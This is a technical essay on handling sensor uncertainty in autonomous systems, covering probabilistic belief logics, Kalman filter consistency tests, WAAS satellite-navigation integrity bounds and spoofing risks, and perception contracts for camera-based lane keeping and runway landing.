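The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, is a calculation, not a logic. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, which Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque first presented in 1995, made degrees of belief part of a logic of action. In their example, a robot's sensor measures 3.1 metres to a wall. The reading should increase the robot's degree of belief that the wall is 3.1 metres away, but doesn't guarantee it.

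Like d4L, the logic in the altimeter proof, their logic represents belief by a set of possible worlds, but it gives each world a weight. The degree of belief in a statement is the share of the total weight in worlds where the statement holds. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (Belle and Levesque, 2018) describes a robot that considers ten distances to a wall, from 2 to 11 units, equally likely. Its degree of belief that the wall is less than 9 units away is 0.7, because seven of the ten distances are below 9.

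A measurement multiplies the weight of each possible world by the probability of getting the observed reading in that world. Suppose the sensor is right half the time, one unit too high a quarter of the time and one unit too low a quarter of the time. After a reading of 9, only the distances 8, 9 and 10 remain, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the belief that the wall is less than 9 units away has dropped to 0.25.

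Belle and Levesque extend the logic to continuous quantities by replacing sums with integrals. Unlike a Kalman filter, the logic doesn't need a complete starting distribution. A designer who knows only that the initial belief in "less than 9" is at least 0.6 can state that and derive what follows.

### When the other vehicle also makes decisions

An older hybrid automaton can store the estimate of a parked car's position in two ordinary variables, because two numbers describe a bell curve. This no longer works if the observed vehicle makes decisions. In Kröger and Fränzle's other example, two ships that cannot communicate meet in a narrow channel with one passing place. One ship turns left if its sideways position is below 0 and right otherwise, but the ship observing it has only a bell-curve estimate of that position.

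The observing ship's software cuts the curve at 0, moves the left piece left and the right piece right, and weights each piece by its probability. The result is a mixture, which is a weighted sum of distributions. The observing ship turns only if its confidence about which way the other ship will go is at least 80%, and otherwise it stops. If its estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, its confidence that the other ship will go right is 69%, so it stops. If the estimate is 1 with the same standard deviation, its confidence is 84%, so it turns towards the opposite shore.

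Like Damm and colleagues' traces, a Bayesian hybrid automaton contains both the true state of the observed vehicle and the belief about it, which is represented by a mixture. It also contains the state of the controller, whose guards test probabilities.

The definition of the measurement step appears to be incomplete. It updates each piece of the mixture separately but gives no rule for changing the weights, even though Bayes' rule requires updating them too. Suppose two equally weighted pieces are centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a sensor whose error has the same standard deviation reads 2. The weight of the left piece should fall from 50% to about 2%. The omission matters little in the ship example, where both ships decide after 15 time units, but it would matter for a ship that watches the other one turn before deciding.

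Kröger and Fränzle know of no comprehensive tool that can verify models with distributions in their state, so they have simulations but no proof. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) had earlier given approximate lower estimates of the probability of staying safe for a related class of systems. Its error bounds assume Gaussian noise and linear motion within each mode.

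### An overconfident update

The filter's arithmetic depends on a correct figure for the sensor's noise. Suppose a car's software predicts that the car ahead is 60 m away, with a standard deviation of 5 m, and a sensor with a standard deviation of 2 m reads 54 m. The precisions, 1/25 = 0.04 and 1/4 = 0.25, add up to 0.29, so the new standard deviation is 1/√0.29, or about 1.86 m. The reading gets 86% of the weight (0.25/0.29) and the prediction 14%, so the new estimate is 54.8 m.

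Now suppose rain has increased the sensor's real standard deviation to 4 m, while the software still assumes 2 m. The weights stay the same, and the actual variance of the estimate is

0.138² × 25 + 0.862² × 16 ≈ 12.4

The actual standard deviation is therefore about 3.5 m, almost twice the computed 1.86 m. The software's 99.7% interval extends three computed standard deviations, or 5.6 m, to each side of the estimate. This is 1.58 actual standard deviations, so the interval contains the true distance about 89% of the time. The belief "the car is within 5.6 m of the estimate" counts as near-certain when δ is 0.003, but it is wrong about 40 times as often as its confidence implies.

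More readings reduce both the computed and the actual error, but the actual error approaches twice the computed error, and coverage falls to about 87%.

### Consistency tests

Engineers detect such a mismatch by comparing errors with the uncertainty that the filter computed. Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, describe the two usual measures. For a single quantity, they are

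NEES = (true value − estimate)² / computed variance of the estimate

NIS = (reading − predicted reading)² / (variance of the prediction + variance of the sensor)

NEES stands for normalised estimation error squared and NIS for normalised innovation squared, where the innovation is the difference between a sensor reading and its predicted value. Engineers need the ground truth to compute NEES, so they do it in simulations or on test drives with a better instrument. A car can compute NIS while driving because it requires only the sensor's readings.

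If the filter's assumptions are correct, both measures follow a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables. For one quantity, the average is 1, and 5% of values exceed 3.84. For two, three or four quantities estimated together, the average is 2, 3 or 4 and the 5% threshold is 5.99, 7.81 or 9.49. In the example with the rain, the measures change as follows:

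| Measure | Average if the assumed 2 m is right | Average at 4 m | Share above 3.84 at 4 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEES | 1 | 3.59 | 30% |
| NIS | 1 | 1.41 | 10% |

NIS changes less because the prediction's uncertainty of 5 m accounts for most of the innovation. A single NIS value above 3.84 is weak evidence, so engineers average many values. Over 100 independent updates, the average for a correct filter lies between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of tests. An average above this range indicates overconfidence, and one below it underconfidence. The NIS test detects the faulty sensor about 71% of the time with 100 updates and almost always with 400. The NEES test, which uses the ground truth, detects it 84% of the time with only ten updates.

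A filter can have the correct average normalized innovation squared (NIS) even when its noise settings are wrong. Chen and colleagues simulated a particle moving in a plane and a filter with wrong values for all four noise settings, one of them almost three times too large. Its average NIS over 100 runs was 2, the same as the correct filter's. The variance of its NIS values was different, so Chen and colleagues' measure uses the variance as well as the average.

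Many trackers also discard readings with a high NIS as outliers before they compute the average. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) derives how much this lowers the average. If the software discards everything above 3.84, a perfect filter has an average of 0.76 instead of 1. The faulty sensor in the rain has an average of 0.88. An engineer who compares 0.88 with 1 will conclude that the filter is too cautious, although it is badly overconfident.

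Trackers for driving often fail the NEES test. *CANMOT* (2026) reports average NEES values of about 40 to 50 for several variants, where a consistent filter would average 9. Tuning the assumed motion noise for each class of object reduced the average to 20.4, so typical errors were still about 1.5 times as large as the tracker computed.

### Errors that pass the innovation test

The innovation test can miss a slowly changing sensor error because it compares the sensor with a prediction that comes largely from the same sensor's earlier readings. Suppose a filter tracks the distance to a moving car, and both its prediction and the sensor have a standard deviation of 2 m. The filter weights them equally, and its estimate has a computed standard deviation of 1.4 m. A fault then adds an error that grows by 5 cm with each reading. The estimate follows the readings, so the fault shifts each innovation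 by only about 10 cm, and the average NIS rises from 1 to about 1.001. After 100 readings, the estimate is almost 5 m too long on average, but the 99.7% interval extends only 4.2 m on either side of it.

Errors that two sensors share can even make the innovation test's results look better. For example, two cameras might each have a standard deviation of 2 m and errors with a correlation of 0.8. If the software treats the errors as independent, it calculates a standard deviation of 1.4 m for the average of the two measurements, when it is actually 1.9 m. The difference between the measurements has a standard deviation of 1.3 m, but the software calculates 2.8 m. This close agreement lowers the NIS, so the test indicates underconfidence even though the estimate is overconfident.

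*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) reports this combination in a simulated mobile-phone network that tracks a drone by radio echoes. The average NIS was 0.55, far below the expected 3, but the average NEES was 23.29 instead of 4. One cause was that the measured signal path was consistently about 8 m too short, with a random spread of only 2.3 m. The readings agreed with each other, so the filter's computed uncertainty shrank while the error remained. Changing the assumed sensor noise could not correct both averages, because increasing it would lower the NEES but push the NIS further below 3.

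With a different antenna, the same system estimated the drone's final height at between 48.9 and 49.3 m in all five runs. The true height was 55 m.

When errors are correlated, engineers can combine estimates using covariance intersection, a rule that remains valid whatever the correlation. It keeps the standard deviation of the two cameras' average at 2 m, so the second camera adds no certainty. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) compared the methods on simulated tracks. Treating the errors as independent caused more overconfidence as the correlation rose, while covariance intersection stayed conservative throughout.

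The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests adding a suspected bias to the quantities that the filter estimates. This only works if something distinguishes the bias from the distance. With a single rangefinder and a parked car, a reading of 42 m fits two cases equally well: a distance of 42 m with no bias, and a distance of 40 m with a bias of 2 m. A second sensor with different faults could distinguish them.

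### Choosing between a distribution and a hard bound

A distribution is the better model if the errors are mostly random and nearly independent, and if engineers have measured their size in the conditions where the car will drive. It lets the car benefit from repeated readings, and without that benefit the car might never pass the parked one. It also suits decisions that the car can revise at the next reading.

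A hard bound is better if an error may stay constant, if nobody knows how the errors are correlated, or if an attacker may be falsifying readings, provided that something about the sensor justifies the bound. The bound doesn't shrink when the same reading is repeated, which is correct for a constant error.

Distributions are also unreliable for very rare errors. Under a Gaussian distribution, the probability of an error beyond six standard deviations is about 1 in 500 million, but confirming that figure with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 billion independent readings without such an error. Satellite navigation therefore uses bounds designed for rare large errors, and other methods derive bounds from recorded data without modeling the noise.

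A designer can also combine the two, with a hard bound for the constant part of the error and a distribution for the random part. For the parked car, suppose the bias is at most 1.5 units and the random error of one reading has a standard deviation of 2 units. After n readings, the car may move if the estimated gap is at least

1.5 + 1.28 × 2/√n

where 1.28 standard deviations correspond to a confidence of 0.9. In the case without room, the car now stays where it is even if every reading is 1.5 units too low. In the case with 1.775 units of room and no actual bias, it typically starts to pass after about 87 readings. But if every reading is 1.5 units too high, it will wait behind the parked car indefinitely, as in the worst-case model.

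## Satellite navigation that bounds its own error

Aviation already enforces a version of the near-certainty requirement, with every part specified numerically. When an aircraft approaches a runway in cloud using satellite navigation, its receiver calculates a position every second, along with a bound that the error should almost never exceed. If the bound is too large for the approach, the receiver stops providing guidance, even if the position is accurate.

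A GPS receiver measures its distance to several satellites by timing their signals. The satellites occasionally transmit misleading data, and GPS on its own does not warn users quickly enough for flight near the ground. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, a textbook chapter on Stanford University's website, explains how regional systems address this problem. In North America, the FAA's Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) measures the errors in the satellites' signals using 38 ground stations at precisely surveyed positions. Central computers use these measurements to calculate corrections and estimate how wrong each corrected signal may still be. Communication satellites then relay the corrections and error estimates to aircraft.

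### From an error estimate to a decision

Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in an online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines the main quantities. The alert limit is the largest position error allowed for an operation. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding that limit and the warning. Navipedia defines the integrity risk as the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit, with or without a warning. Many engineers leave out errors that trigger a timely warning, as the first section did. A receiver in flight can't measure its own error, so it computes a protection level, a bound that the error exceeds with at most a very small, specified probability.

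*Advanced RAIM*, another chapter on Stanford's website, gives the limits for LPV-200, a procedure that guides an aircraft down to 200 feet above the ground:

| Quantity | Limit for LPV-200 |
| --- | --- |
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach |

The time to alert corresponds to the delay in Damm and colleagues' rule. In 6 seconds, an airliner flying at 70 m/s on a 3° glide path travels 420 m and descends 22 m.

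The receiver repeats the same steps every second:

1. It calculates the position from the corrected distances to the satellites.
2. It combines the uncertainties of those distances into a vertical and a horizontal standard deviation.
3. It multiplies the vertical one by 5.33 and the horizontal one by 6.0 to get the two protection levels.
4. It compares each protection level with its alert limit. If either is larger, LPV-200 is unavailable and the pilot has to use another procedure or break off the approach.

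For example, a vertical standard deviation of 4 m gives a protection level of 5.33 × 4 = 21.3 m. This is below the 35 m limit for LPV-200, so the approach can continue if the horizontal check also passes. A standard deviation of 7 m gives 37.3 m, which is too high for LPV-200. The aircraft could still fly an LPV approach, which has a vertical limit of 50 m but guides it only down to 250 feet. The largest standard deviation that LPV-200 allows is 35/5.33, or about 6.6 m.

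The multiplier of 5.33 follows from the permitted risk. The WAAS formula allows the error to exceed a protection level in one of every 10 million approaches, half the total in the table, and assigns 98% of this risk to vertical errors. The vertical share is therefore 9.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is the probability that a Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations. The remaining 2% gives the horizontal multiplier.

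In the first section's terms, the protection level is ε and 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ is δ. The altimeter's ε was fixed in advance, whereas the receiver computes a new one every second. Comparing the protection level with the alert limit serves the same purpose as comparing ε with the robustness margin.

The permitted risk covers all approaches, but the risk when guidance is available is almost the same, since guidance is available more than 99% of the time in most of the United States. The selection effect from the traffic-jam example is also largely absent. The protection level depends on the satellites' positions and the transmitted uncertainties, not on the position the receiver has just measured, so passing the check doesn't select for moments with large errors.

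### Why the Gaussian is wider than the errors

The uncertainty of each distance comes from four sources: errors in the satellite's clock and orbit, delay in the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere), delay in the lower atmosphere, and noise and signal reflections at the receiver. The receiver adds their variances. If the standard deviations are 1 m, 2 m, 0.2 m and 0.4 m, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 4 + 0.04 + 0.16), or about 2.3 m. The satellites' arrangement in the sky determines how much this error affects the altitude. With a typical geometric factor of 1.75, the vertical standard deviation is 4 m, as in the example above.

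This calculation assumes Gaussian errors, but in practice large errors are more common than a Gaussian predicts. The SBAS chapter shows this with ionospheric data. In a Gaussian distribution, 95% of errors lie within 1.96 standard deviations and 99.9% within 3.29, so dividing the measured 95% limit by 1.96 and the measured 99.9% limit by 3.29 should give the same standard deviation. Instead, the 99.9% limit gives a larger one, especially on days when the ionosphere is disturbed.

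Suppose that 95% of errors are within 2 m and 99.9% are within 5 m. A Gaussian that matches the first figure has a standard deviation of 1.02 m, and one that matches the second has a standard deviation of 1.52 m. Using 1.02 m would put 99.9% of errors within 3.4 m, which is too optimistic. WAAS therefore transmits a deliberately enlarged standard deviation, so that the Gaussian also covers the rare large errors. This makes the system underconfident about ordinary errors, since a standard deviation of 1.52 m puts 95% of them within 3.0 m instead of 2 m.

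A more realistic distribution would avoid this, but each WAAS message has only 250 bits and takes a second to send. A Gaussian needs one number per satellite, which WAAS sends as a four-bit code, and receivers can combine Gaussians by adding variances.

The hardest part is deciding how much to widen the error bound. On one quiet day, nearly every measurement across the network showed an ionospheric delay of about 8 m. A day later, during a severe storm, the delays ranged from almost zero to more than 20 m and differed greatly between neighbouring places. WAAS detects such storms with a chi-squared test, similar to the consistency tests for trackers, and then raises the stated uncertainty so far that aircraft can't use it for the most demanding approaches.

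The ground stations can also miss a disturbance that lies between them, so the designers always assume more random variation than the measurements show. They keep the storm detectors triggered for some time after the ionosphere appears calm, and add a further allowance where stations are sparse. These allowances are assumptions about what the network can't detect, so their size depends on judgement and past storms.

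### Allowing for faulty satellites

A Gaussian error model can't reasonably cover satellite faults. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact of Spoofing...* (2026) reports nine GPS satellite faults from 2008 to 2025. In the worst, in June 2012, the error reached 448 m. A Gaussian wide enough to include that error would make every protection level too large to be useful.

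In WAAS, the ground system deals with most faults before they reach the aircraft's calculation. A large Kalman filter estimates the corrections. It has an excellent record, but it is so complex that nobody has analysed all the ways it could fail, so the designers treat it as untrusted. The safety argument depends instead on a much simpler monitor, which checks the filter's output against the stations' measurements. For each satellite, the monitor selects the smallest of 14 uncertainty values that keeps the probability of an undetected fault low enough. If none is large enough, WAAS marks the satellite as unusable.

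A receiver can also look for faults itself by checking whether measurements from different satellites agree. *Advanced RAIM* illustrates this with two measurements of the same position, 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. They differ by about 7 times the standard deviation of such a difference, so at least one is almost certainly faulty. The test would miss an error shared equally by both measurements, because they would still agree.

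The planned method that gives the chapter its title calculates the position once with all satellites and again without each suspect. If any two results differ by more than a threshold, the receiver raises an alert or looks for a consistent set of satellites. Otherwise, it finds the vertical protection level (VPL) from

2Q(VPL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = permitted risk

Q(z) is the probability that a Gaussian error exceeds z standard deviations in one direction. The first term covers normal errors with all satellites in use, which have standard deviation σ₀. Each further term covers one possible fault, with probability pₖ. An undetected fault can shift the position by up to the threshold Tₖ from the position calculated without the suspect satellite. The error in that second position has standard deviation σₖ.

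Suppose eight satellites each have a fault probability pₖ of 1 in 100,000, σ₀ is 3 m, every σₖ is 4 m and every threshold is 12 m. With a permitted risk of 1 in 10 million, the protection level would be 16.0 m if faults were impossible. Allowing for faults raises it to 24.1 m. If the fault probability were ten times as high, the protection level would rise only to 26.6 m, because the Gaussian's tail falls steeply. A moderate error in pₖ therefore changes the bound only slightly.

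Faults that affect many satellites at once are more dangerous, because the signals can then all point to the same wrong position. Russia's GLONASS has had two such faults, according to *Advanced RAIM*, but GPS has had none. A receiver that uses only one constellation may be unable to detect such a fault, so the calculation works only if these faults are very unlikely. The GPS operator has committed to keeping the probability at or below 1 in 100 million. *Advanced RAIM* notes that service history alone can't establish probabilities this low, so regulators also have to rely on operators' commitments, for which the operators are unlikely to accept liability.

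### Errors compared with their bounds

At a ground station with a known position, engineers can compare every protection level with the actual error. They plot the error on the horizontal axis of a Stanford diagram and the protection level on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal, and the alert limit appears as both a vertical and a horizontal line. These examples use the vertical limit of 35 m:

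| Actual error | Protection level | Region of the diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m | 21 m | normal operation |
| 2 m | 45 m | unavailable, although the position is accurate |
| 25 m | 21 m | misleading information |
| 40 m | 21 m | hazardously misleading information |
| 60 m | 45 m | unavailable, and the bound is wrong too |

The bound holds for every point above the diagonal. Information is misleading when the bound has failed but the error is still small enough for the approach. It is hazardously misleading when the receiver permits an approach for which the error is too large. The FAA defines hazardously misleading information more strictly, as any error that exceeds its protection level and that WAAS has not corrected within 6.2 seconds.

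The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers about 319 million one-second samples from 41 sites between October and December 2025. It records no hazardous event in that period or since WAAS became available to the public in August 2000. The largest vertical error was 11.1 m, at Iqaluit in northern Canada on 3 December, during strong ionospheric activity. The protection level was then about 45 m, so the receiver would already have ruled out LPV-200.

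The largest horizontal error relative to its protection level was 38%, at Puerto Vallarta in Mexico. The largest vertical one was 32%, in Chicago, which equals 1.7 of the assumed standard deviations. If the vertical errors had followed the assumed Gaussian, about 9% of samples, or 28 million, would have been larger. None were, which indicates how far the designers widened the distribution.

Wider bounds reduce availability. LPV-200 was available 100% of the time in Atlanta, but only 98.9% in Barrow, Alaska, 92.6% in Iqaluit and 87.2% in Puerto Vallarta. In Mexico City, about 1.8% of approaches would have lost LPV-200 guidance partway through. Most of the losses followed disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, which made the ionosphere unpredictable. According to Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS Constellation Specific Monthly Analysis Summary April 2026* (2026), the vertical protection level of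 India's system, GAGAN, peaked near 200 m in April 2026. That bound was too wide for any approach, but the system still reported its uncertainty.

Three months of data can't confirm a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, especially because errors a few seconds apart are nearly identical. WAAS also uses most of the sites to compute its corrections, which could make the results look better than they would elsewhere. However, no error exceeded 30% of its bound at the six sites that belong to a separate FAA test network. All 41 sites have fixed antennas, so the figures don't include problems with aircraft equipment.

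### Jamming and spoofing

*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2024), published by the airline trade association IATA, distinguishes two kinds of deliberate interference. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals. Spoofing imitates those signals and causes the receiver to calculate a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit.

Jamming mainly reduces availability. As a receiver loses satellites, its protection level grows until it exceeds the alert limit, or the receiver can no longer compute a position. Either way, the pilot learns that the guidance is unusable.

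Spoofing can invalidate the guarantee because the error model does not account for deliberately chosen errors. The protection level is calculated from the satellites' arrangement and the stated uncertainties, and neither indicates whether the signals are genuine. If false signals consistently place an aircraft 500 m from its true position, the standard deviation may still be 4 m and the vertical protection level 21.3 m. A check for agreement between satellites would also pass because the false signals agree with each other, just as it can miss a fault that affects a whole constellation.

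False correction messages are a particular concern because they contain both the corrections and the figures for how far to trust them. Inside GNSS estimates that such messages could cause position errors of up to 32 km in the service that aircraft use now, and up to 6 km in its planned two-frequency successor. Two GPS satellites have never had a fault at the same time, so the article proposes that a receiver reject the correction service if two or more satellites seem to need implausibly large corrections. It also proposes excluding any single satellite that needs a correction of more than 30 m.

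These rules would reduce the largest possible error to between 300 m and 1,500 m for the current service, not counting false ionospheric corrections. That is still many times the 40 m limit, so the rules would limit the harm but not restore the guarantee. Comparing the result with a position calculated without any corrections would be more effective, but it requires more computation. Digital signatures, which would let receivers verify that a message is authentic, are still several years away.

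Interference has become common in some regions. From August 2021 to June 2024, aircraft in IATA's data programme recorded more than 580,000 losses of GPS signal in about 18.4 million flights. Hotspots included the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the Baltic. The Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan's *Mitigation of Consequences of Failures in GPS / GNSS* (2026) shows that reports of lost or degraded signals in Kazakhstan's airspace rose from 0.77 per 10,000 flights in 2023 to 5.54 in 2024, 15.32 in 2025 and 18.33 in the first quarter of 2026. Crews may have become more willing to report, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of more than twentyfold.

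These rates are far higher than an integrity risk of 1 in 10 million. About a third of the Kazakh reports concerned the approach phase, or roughly 5 per 10,000 flights in 2025. If the receiver accepted a false position in only 1% of those cases, the risk would be about 50 times the permitted value. The protection level calculation would still be correct for genuine signals, but it would no longer describe the actual risk in that airspace.

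Official advice relies on position sources other than satellites. Kazakhstan's regulator tells crews to check for warnings before the flight, compare their position with ground radio beacons, inertial sensors and visual references, confirm it with air traffic control, and then fly a conventional approach. Controllers should monitor traffic closely and prepare for large-scale interference, and the authorities should keep conventional landing systems working. IATA gives airlines similar advice and recommends simulator training.

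Receiver problems can continue after the interference ends. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover, and the Kazakh guidance warns that a receiver may seem to have recovered while it still holds false data. False positions can also set off "pull up" terrain warnings. After several false warnings, pilots may trust the system less and respond late to a real one.

### Whether cars need the same bounds

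Cars, trains and ships can receive the same corrections, but their designers may not want aviation's wide bounds. Pullen, Walter and Enge argue in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* that most of these users could safely apply narrower ones. The disagreement is about how to treat rare conditions that a user could in principle know about but doesn't.

Aviation uses "specific risk", which assumes that every credible danger of this kind is present in its worst form and requires the bound to hold even then. "Average risk" instead weights each condition by its probability. Suppose the standard deviation is normally 1 m but rises to 5 m for about five minutes a year, during a disturbance the receiver can't detect. For a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, specific risk requires a bound of 26.7 m and average risk only 12.9 m. But during the disturbance, 1% of errors would exceed the smaller bound,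 a rate 100,000 times higher than stated. The same effect occurred in the car that was well calibrated over a year but overconfident at night.

Pullen and colleagues object that specific risk builds aviation's aversion to danger into what looks like a probability, so other users can't adjust it to their own needs. They also object that it directs effort towards a few unusual scenarios. In a related system based at airports, much of the safety work concerned a 40 m error that they consider less likely than 1 in 10 billion per approach. Engineers may then neglect more likely dangers, such as several identical receivers failing for the same reason. Pullen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has contributed to aviation's safety record.

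Their evidence comes from WAAS data for 2004 to 2010. At the time of each quarter's largest error, the protection level was on average more than five times the error. They therefore tentatively suggest that average-risk users could divide vertical protection levels by 4 and horizontal ones by 2.5. For the horizontal figure, they excluded a 12 m error in Cleveland that they consider spurious. Excluding an outlier is risky when the purpose is to bound rare errors, but it would be justified if the measurement was faulty.

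In the FAA's data from late 2025, horizontal bounds divided by 2.5 would have held at all 41 sites, though the worst error at Puerto Vallarta would have reached 94% of the reduced bound. Vertical bounds divided by 4 would have failed at eight sites, including Chicago. Those failures are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, even if a few magnetic storms caused most of them.

The proposal still works for the horizontal bound, which is the one road vehicles mainly need, but the reduced bound is too wide for many driving tasks. At sites in the contiguous United States, the 99th percentile of the horizontal protection level ranged from 10.7 m to 19.1 m. Dividing by 2.5 gives 4.3 m to 7.6 m, which may be enough to identify the road but not a lane about 3.5 m wide.

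In cities, the aviation bound can also be too narrow. Its allowance for reflected signals assumes an aircraft with a clear view of the sky. Between tall buildings, a car may receive a signal only after it has bounced off a wall, which makes the satellite seem farther away than it is. WAAS can't correct this error, because its ground stations don't receive the same reflection. Either kind of risk calculation therefore needs an error model for streets before a car's software can rely on the resulting bound.

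## Steering and landing by camera

A car that keeps to its lane by camera relies on a neural network to turn each image into a position. Satellite navigation has an error model for every part of the measurement, but nobody has a comparable model for such a network, because its errors depend on light, weather and road markings in ways that no one can fully describe.

To prove software correct, engineers need a specification that states the right output for every input. For a program that sorts numbers, this takes one line. For a classifier that recognises pedestrians, the specification would have to define, in pixel values, every image that shows a pedestrian, even one in heavy rain or half hidden behind a van. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, point out that nobody can formally characterise the images a camera may capture in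 a given situation. Labelled training images give the right output only for images that someone has already collected, so they can't replace the specification.

Astorga and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the error in the network's estimate instead. A lane-keeping controller needs only the car's heading and its distance from the centre of the lane from each image. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, note that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel colours but easy to state how far the estimated distance may be from the true one. Simulators and instrumented test tracks supply the true values. A perception contract is a condition on pairs of true and estimated values under which the rest of the system is safe.

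### Starting from the controller

The method begins with a controller that engineers have already proved safe for perfect perception. Their proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. With x for the true state and y for the estimate, a condition C is a perception contract if

Inv(x) and C(x, y) ⟹ Inv(x′)

where x′ is any state that can follow when the controller acts on y. If the network's estimates satisfy C in every state the vehicle reaches, the invariant always holds, by the same induction as in the altimeter proof. This also assumes that the model of the vehicle and its surroundings allows for everything the real ones can do.

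In the lane-keeping experiment, an electric vehicle drives in a 4 m wide lane and adjusts its steering every 0.05 seconds. The invariant is that √(d² + ψ²) never increases, where d is the distance from the centre in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. Suppose the car is 1 m right of the centre, parallel to the lane and moving at 2.8 m/s. By the equations in the paper, an estimate of "3 m to the right" makes it steer sharply left, so it gets about 6 cm closer to the centre in one step and the invariant holds despite the 2 m error. An estimate of "0.2 m to the left" is only 1.2 m wrong, but it makes the car steer right, away from the centre.

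The permitted error therefore depends on its direction and on the car's position, so a single ε would be either too strict or too lax. If the car is only 0.1 m to the right of the centre, an error of 0.2 m in the wrong direction breaks the invariant, even though a car that close to the centre is in no danger. Because this is too strict, Astorga and colleagues also use a relaxed invariant, which lets the value rise as long as it stays below 1. The value is at most 1.23 at the start, so the car's centre stays within 1.23 m of the middle of the lane, which extends 2 m on each side.

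### Learning a contract from images

The full set of tolerable errors is usually too complicated to write down, so a program searches for a simpler condition that lies inside it:

1. It runs the network on images with known true values and keeps the pairs that preserve the invariant as positive examples.
2. It builds a decision tree that separates all positive examples from all negative ones. Each test in the tree is a simple inequality, such as "the sum of these two values is below 0.4".
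3. A solver searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant.
4. If the solver finds one, the program adds it as a negative example and returns to step 2. Otherwise, the tree is the contract.

Rounding sometimes causes the solver to return only pairs that the tree already excludes. Astorga and colleagues then accept the contract, although they acknowledge that this is not a proof.

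One of the learned contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing slightly towards it. It requires only that the heading error is below 0.132 radians (about 7.6°) and that the distance error in metres plus the heading error in radians is below 0.163. It sets no lower limits, because errors in the other direction only make the car steer harder towards the centre.

For the lane-keeping contracts, the researchers used 24,144 simulated images of two-, four- and six-lane roads, by day and at dawn. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into 40 regions. In 30 of these, every estimate preserved the relaxed invariant. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the program found contracts for all 40 regions when the tree could use the true and estimated values separately, and for 36 when it could use only the differences between them. At a constant 2.8 m/s, it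 found contracts for 33 regions with the separate values and 38 with only the differences, so letting the tree use the separate values did not always help.

A repeat of the experiment used a farm robot that drives at 0.2 m/s between rows of corn 0.76 m apart. From 7,733 images of five simulated fields, the program found contracts for all 25 regions with the richer tests and for 18 with the simpler ones.

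New simulated drives, 800 for the car and 400 for the robot, showed how well the contracts sort harmless errors from harmful ones. With the richer tests and the relaxed invariant, the car's contracts sorted 99.89% of cases correctly in the safe regions and 88.57% in the regions with known failures. For the robot, the figures were 100% and 99.49%.

These percentages don't measure how often the network is right. When the car was near the edge of the road and pointing away from the centre, the network often failed and the controller drove off the road. A contract can be valid in such a region even if the network often violates it there.

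A contract can also reveal a danger that a successful test drive would miss. In one image, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes, but the network detects only two, so the software estimates that the car is in the left one and doesn't correct its heading. The invariant still holds at low speed, but the same estimate would break it at a higher speed. This image would pass a slow test drive that checks only the car's position, but it violates the contract, which has to hold for every speed in the model.

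### Landing on a runway

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend the method from safety to stability, which means that the vehicle converges on its intended path. The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that decreases along every possible motion until the vehicle gets there. Their contract assigns to each true state x a set of estimates M(x), a ball whose centre and radius vary with x. It has to meet two conditions:

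- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the Lyapunov function decreases whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

A larger M(x) makes conformance easier and correctness harder. The algorithm first fits M(x) to sampled images so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside it. It then divides the states into a fine grid and checks whether the Lyapunov function decreases everywhere outside the target. If it doesn't, the algorithm removes some of the environmental conditions and fits M(x) again. The algorithm produces a contract and the operating conditions for which it is meant to hold.

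Li and colleagues applied this method to a simulated aircraft that starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 10 m/s along a 3° slope. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The goal is to stay within 3.6 m of the planned path. One set of images came from a simulator, with ambient light between 0.2 and 1.2 (1.0 is normal) and sun angles between −0.1 and 0.6 radians. The other came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light between 0.6 and 1 and snow levels between 0 and 0.4. For both sets, the algorithm found a contract and conditions under which the landing is stable. These conditions formed irregular regions rather than simple ranges.

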